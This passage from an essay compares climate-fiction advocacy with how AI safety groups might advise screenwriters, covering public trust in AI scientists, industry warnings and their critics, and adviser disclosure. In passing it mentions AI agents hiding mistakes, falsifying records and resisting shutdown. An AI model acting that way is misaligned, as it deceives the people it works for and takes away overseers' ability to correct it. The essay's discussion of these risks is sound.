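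The two groups would also push writers in different directions. Good Energy steers them away from stories about the end of the world and towards ordinary life, where the evidence is strongest. Many AI safety groups want writers to keep the end of the world in the story but change its cause. A writer who avoids climate stories because they all seem to be about the apocalypse has the same reason to avoid stories about AI catastrophe, even if they portray the AI's motives correctly.

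The Royal Society's workshop on earlier technologies heard a related warning that talking about the effects of climate change decades away can leave people feeling powerless or uninterested. The experts suggested looking for new stories about AI in its everyday uses. If an AI safety group followed Good Energy's example closely, its guide would include more stories about everyday failures, such as a scheduling agent that hides its mistakes, and fewer about extinction than some of its donors might want.

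### Whether *The Terminator* helps or hurts

According to the AI blockbuster proposal, *The Terminator* has made the danger of AI look silly, which is plausible. The Royal Society reports that British newspapers and news sites have favoured pictures of the Terminator for articles on AI safety, and a reader who sees such a picture above a report on software testing may reasonably stop reading. The Norwich filmgoers' reaction to *The Day After Tomorrow* suggests a similar effect.

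Still, anyone who has seen *The Terminator* is already familiar with the idea that a machine might turn on the people who built it. Fear can also be useful. Some participants in the Royal Society's workshops thought that frightening images of nuclear power had helped make its engineers careful about safety. But nuclear fear drew on the bombing of Hiroshima, and there has been no comparable event with AI.

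Polls make it harder than it was a few years ago to argue that the film made the danger look silly. 73% of Americans are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, which would be unlikely if the film had made the danger look absurd to most people. Nobody can say what the figure would be without the film. But in 2023, when fewer real incidents were drawing people's attention away from the films, YouGov found that 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race.

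Fiction is more likely to do harm by leading people to watch for the wrong signs. Someone who expects an army of robots has no reason to care that an AI office agent falsified a record or that a company skipped a test. The Future of Life Institute found that most people misjudge AI's ability to resist shutdown, which fits this account, but ignorance would explain it just as well.

A cheap experiment could separate the two effects. Researchers would give everyone the same news report on the Hugging Face incident and randomly vary the picture above it: a Terminator, a room full of servers, or nothing. Then they would ask whether readers believed the report, how worried they were, and what they would want an inspector to check. If the Terminator made readers less likely to believe the report, that would support the argument in the blockbuster proposal. If readers still believed the report but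 wanted inspectors to look for armed robots, the film would instead be misleading them about the danger, which a better film could correct.

In the meantime, a consultant can make use of the Terminator films. A writer who asks "So, like Skynet?" has already accepted that a machine might fight back when people try to switch it off. The consultant can agree with that and then explain why the machine wouldn't need skeletal robots to do it.

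## Who gives the advice and whether writers and audiences trust them

A consultant can explain why a dangerous AI wouldn't need a robot body, but the explanation only helps if the screenwriter believes her. Climate advisers mostly pass on the findings of university scientists, whom the oil industry spent years trying to discredit. AI advisers pass on warnings that come partly from the AI industry itself, which many of the screenwriters they approach think stole their work.

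### How the public rates AI scientists

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, compared American adults' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Using a national panel, they asked 1,538 people about climate scientists in November 2023. They asked about AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024, with 1,555 people, and in February 2025, with 1,716. Thirteen questions covered five factors: credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to the public. Scores ran from 1 to 5, with 5 the most favourable.

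AI scientists had the lowest average score across the 13 questions in 2025, at 2.97, compared with 3.26 for climate scientists and 3.30 for scientists in general. The gap was modest overall but much larger on some questions than on others.

| | Climate scientists, 2023 | AI scientists, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.83 | 3.65 |
| Trustworthy | 3.62 | 2.97 |
| Share my values | 3.31 | 2.67 |
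| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.99 | 2.33 |
| Catch mistakes | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Benefit me | 3.29 | 3.34 |

Walter and colleagues attribute the low ratings to a belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences. AI scientists got their lowest scores on that question in both years, but the gaps for trustworthiness and shared values are almost as large, so this belief can't be the whole explanation. Novelty doesn't explain much either, since the ratings hardly changed between 2024 and 2025 while more people took up AI tools.

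The public thinks AI scientists are nearly as competent as climate scientists but much less trustworthy. If a character who works as a researcher at an AI company announces in the first act that the new model is dangerous, viewers will probably believe she knows her subject but question her motives. The script can address their doubts by showing that the warning harms her own interests.

AI scientists have one advantage over climate scientists in that opinions of them depend much less on politics. Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, but in 2025 they rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher. Ideology accounted for 31% of the variation in ratings of climate scientists and 2% in ratings of AI scientists.

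If liberals and conservatives are about equally far from the average, conservatives rated climate scientists at roughly 2.6 and AI scientists at roughly 2.8, while liberals rated them at roughly 3.9 and 3.1. By this rough estimate, it is mainly liberals who trust AI scientists less than climate scientists. An AI safety group might therefore start from a slightly better position than NRDC did with the centre-right viewers whom NRDC's staff worked hard to reach.

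That may not last. Walter said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet". That was before President Trump called fears of extinction a hoax.

The survey also had no separate question about AI safety researchers. When asked about AI scientists, some respondents may have pictured a university professor and others an engineer at OpenAI. People who rate AI scientists poorly for causing unintended consequences already agree with part of what AI safety groups say, so they might trust an adviser who criticises the companies more than they trust the companies' own scientists. Researchers could test this by showing people the same warning, randomly attributed to a company engineer, a professor or a safety nonprofit.

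### Oil companies denied the danger, while AI companies announce it

For decades, oil companies paid for harmful campaigns that cast doubt on climate science, so nobody could think that a scientist who warned about burning oil was helping to sell it. Critics of AI companies may face that suspicion, because the companies also warn about AI. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI described the dangers of their own products in essays, social media posts and speeches to the United Nations.

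In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that such warnings protect the companies. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that monitors automated decision-making, published the essay in its newsletter in April, before the latest round of warnings. Kayser-Bril compares AI companies with tobacco companies, whose executives met in December 1953 to discuss the evidence against smoking. They decided to ask for more evidence instead of attacking the findings, and "more research is needed" became their standard answer to regulators. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives avoid regulation differently, by talking about harm that hasn't happened yet.

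The evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them stopped work. Politicians were then discussing discrimination, deepfakes and the European Union's AI Act, which could have cost the companies a lot of money. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. In the same speech she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had helped design in the United States, and according to Kayser-Bril she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. On this account, talk of extinction made present harms look small and made the companies look like the only ones able to control their inventions.

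This shows that the warnings could have helped the companies, but not that the companies made them for that reason. Kayser-Bril has no document showing that they did, and thinks executives more likely noticed how well the message worked than met in secret to plan it. Nonprofits, not the companies, started both of the 2023 appeals. The Future of Life Institute organised the call for a moratorium, and the Center for AI Safety published the warning that von der Leyen repeated, which many academics also signed. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are evidence against the claim that such warnings distract the public, but the experiments didn't test politicians, who are Kayser-Bril's main concern.

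Kayser-Bril's best point is about which harms companies admit to. When Meta and YouTube were accused in court of designing addictive products, their experts argued that the evidence was too weak. A company has more reason to dispute a harm it is being sued over than one that may never happen. But OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies now warning most loudly about AI catastrophe, were not defendants in that case.

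*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, examined what the two companies stood to gain in September. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public and needed new capital. The American midterm elections were weeks away, and because there were no federal rules, the companies had a chance to set the terms of their own safety checks. Sarah Shoker, a former leader of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction was again drawing attention away from existing risks, such as military AI systems that already kill people.

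In a shorter version of the report, Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, argued that smaller competitors will find it harder to raise money if investors come to see the largest companies as the safest. He called this "a wall or a moat" and expected the companies to use safety as the reason for building it.

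These motives are plausible, but a screenwriter can't judge from them whether the warnings are true, since a warning can be true even if the person giving it stands to profit. The critics also disagree about what the warnings do. Kayser-Bril thinks they help companies escape regulation, whereas David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, dismisses calls for a slowdown as fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

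The companies' actions are better evidence of their beliefs than their statements, but that evidence is mixed. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Pausing is expensive, which makes publicity a less likely motive. Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for years. But it had also dropped a pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

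### Staff who give something up

Warnings are harder to explain away when the people giving them lose money by doing so. Jacob Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

Coxon does still have shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and could benefit if talk of all-powerful AI raises the value of the whole industry. But he was calling for a pause in development, which would be unlikely to make OpenAI more valuable, and any gain from those shares was speculative, unlike his certain sacrifice at Anthropic.

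Other researchers have left over safety. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported several departures from OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February. Mills points out that people who resigned earlier had worked at their companies for years and presumably kept their shares, so leaving may have cost them less.

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon's resignation was different because important people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. They kept their jobs, so they gave up less than Coxon did, but they risked annoying their employer just before it sold shares. By October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) was describing a rebellion by elite researchers at the leading companies.

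All this is good evidence that many of the people giving warnings are sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are right, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. An adviser who tells a writer Coxon's story should use it to answer the charge that the warnings are a marketing stunt, and rely on other evidence to show that AI is dangerous.

The behaviour of AI companies also changes what kind of villain a writer can use. A climate thriller can centre on a hidden memo in which an oil company's own scientists predict the warming that it denies in public. A similar memo in an AI thriller would surprise nobody, because the head of the company has already described the danger in a speech. The writer might do better with a meeting in which everyone believes the warning but continues the work, because each has a reason to think a competitor would be worse. Coxon told Mills that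 he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that people under pressure to race would skip steps. A character with that fear has no crime to expose, so she has to persuade her colleagues that a reasonable decision today will lead to a terrible one next year.

### What Hollywood has at stake

Consultants on AI have to advise writers who fear that AI will replace them, a problem climate consultants never had. In 2023 American screenwriters and actors went on strike, partly over AI. The actors' strike was the longest in SAG-AFTRA's history, according to Understanding AI's *An AI “tsunami” is coming for Hollywood*, which is based on interviews with nine people who make films and videos. The complaints about AI were that companies train models on artists' work without asking or paying, that the models will take jobs, and that their output isn't good art.

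The argument had hardly changed by autumn 2026. Five days after Coxon resigned, the Writers' Guild of Great Britain published a speech on AI by the screenwriter Jack Thorne, under a headline calling on writers to fight "the destruction of our profession" (Woodley, 2026, *Writers are facing our moment of enclosure*). Later that month Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former head of DreamWorks, urged artists to negotiate over consent, credit and pay (Lang, 2026, *Katzenberg On AI In Animation, Artist Jobs, And Compensation*). In November the producer Cary Woods listed similar concerns in an opinion piece broadly in favour of AI (Woods, 2026, *Hollywood's AI debate risks forgetting great stories still matter*). People in the industry seem to see the argument as one about ownership and work, even when they disagree about whether to use AI.

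Studios also have a commercial interest in AI. In July, Digital Journal's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026) reported that studios were forming partnerships with AI start-ups. Many individuals use AI without saying so. A talent agent told Understanding AI that many people want "plausible deniability", and described a major director's editor who sometimes uses AI without others knowing.

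Some of the most powerful people in the business have been trying to agree on how to use AI. Kathleen Kennedy, the producer, and Susan Ruskin, a dean at the American Film Institute, organised private meetings between filmmakers, studio executives and technology companies. The first took place in November 2023, just after the strikes, in the Los Angeles studio of an artist who works with AI. In August 2026 the group held a 120-person event and published its first framework. Rushfield (2026), a journalist who had attended the meetings on condition that they stayed off the record, describes the framework in *First Look*.

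The framework distinguishes between uses of AI that people had been lumping together, from familiar editing tools to a synthetic performance that replaces an actor. It favours what the group calls "Human Generative Workflows", in which artists keep detailed control over what the technology produces. It covers how people make films, not what they should say about AI in them. Technology companies helped shape the discussion, and a Google vice president was among those who spoke to Rushfield about it. AI companies therefore already have allies in Hollywood, before any AI safety group arrives.

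### Does this make writers more willing to tell AI stories?

Good Energy had to persuade writers that climate change wouldn't bore their audience. Few writers need persuading that AI is interesting. Many are angry about it and have had a manager suggest that software could do their job. That should make them more willing to write about AI, but mainly about AI that threatens their own work.

There is some evidence that people with this concern will also support broader AI rules. SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, and campaigned against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. That bill does little for an actor who fears a digital double, so the union was evidently willing to support rules that went beyond its members' contracts. But endorsing a bill takes much less work than writing a screenplay, and union officials don't decide what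 members write.

Nobody seems to have surveyed screenwriters on the subject. I suspect Hollywood's own dispute over AI makes stories about AI more likely but reduces the share that are about losing control of it. A writer who will only write one script about AI may well write about a producer who replaces writers with it.

A consultant could start with the part of the dispute that concerns control. A director who insists on approving every shot an AI tool produces already understands why a person might have to approve what an AI agent does at a power station. In both cases the machine may follow its instructions and still produce a result nobody wanted, and it works so fast that people are tempted to stop checking. The director can see this without accepting any estimate of extinction risk.

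The consultant should also avoid scolding writers for using AI. Good Energy found that guilt about their carbon footprints made writers reluctant to address climate change. A writer who has secretly used a chatbot to fix a second act could feel just as compromised, and needs to hear that using AI doesn't disqualify anyone from writing about AI companies.

Studios could be a bigger obstacle than writers. An executive who has just signed a deal with an AI start-up might not want the villain to resemble a business partner. The *Mission: Impossible* films show that studios are willing to make films about dangerous AI, but the AI in those films, the Entity, began as a government weapon. A consultant who wants the story to include a commercial AI company and its shortcuts would probably meet more resistance than one who only wants the machine to behave plausibly.

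### What an adviser should disclose

Writers who distrust the AI industry are likely to ask advisers bluntly who pays them, whether that funder trained its model on the writers' scripts, and whether a chatbot wrote the advisers' notes. An adviser who hesitates over any of these questions may not get a second meeting.

A search found no rules on what script advisers must disclose, so AI safety groups would have to set their own. They should name their main funders and the laws they campaign for, and say whether the adviser has worked for an AI company or owns shares in one. Coxon's interview is a reasonable model because it covers both the Anthropic shares he gave up and the OpenAI shares he kept. An adviser could disclose this in two sentences at the top of the notes: "A foundation that wants governments to ban superintelligence pays for our work. The engineer who read your script left OpenAI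 in March and still owns shares."

Money can also reach writers through an intermediary, as with the Future of Life Institute's grant to Hollywood, Health & Society. There is nothing improper about the grant, but a writer who calls the programme with a question about AI should learn who paid for that part of its work.

Climate advisers also have interests. NRDC campaigns for climate laws, and so does the Sierra Club, one of Good Energy's early funders. These interests matter less when the advice is about basic science, because a suspicious writer can check it with almost any climate scientist.

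AI experts disagree, so an AI group influences a writer through its choice of experts, even if everyone is honest. If a group hires ten advisers who all think an advanced system would resist being switched off, each can give a sincere opinion, but a writer who consults all ten will wrongly conclude that the question is settled. Naming the funder wouldn't correct that impression, though it would give the writer a reason to ask someone else.

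Climate and AI guides would both mix established facts with disputed judgements. An account of what METR found in the logs of misbehaving agents can be reliable whoever pays for it. When Good Energy asks for an electric stove on screen, it is choosing what to promote, and the physics of warming doesn't determine whether a drama should include one.

A group could pay a well-informed sceptic to review the disputed parts of its AI guide, then print any objections that remain. It could also give writers the sceptic's phone number. This would cost little, and a writer who needs a credible opponent for the heroine might find the number the most useful thing in the guide.

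An AI safety group should also refuse money from AI companies for this work. Kayser-Bril's suspicion would be hard to answer if a company that profits from seeming powerful were paying for scripts in which its products could end the world. The companies' employees can still advise writers if they do so unpaid and disclose their shares. Some of what a writer needs to know, such as how engineers react when a test goes wrong, is known mainly to people who work there.

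Viewers need less detail. If an adviser only answered questions and the writers decided what to use, a line in the credits is enough. If an advocacy group paid for part of a film, the filmmakers should disclose this clearly in the credits. Journalists could discover a secret payment for a film about extinction, and people who believe in a Doomer Industrial Complex would treat it as evidence.
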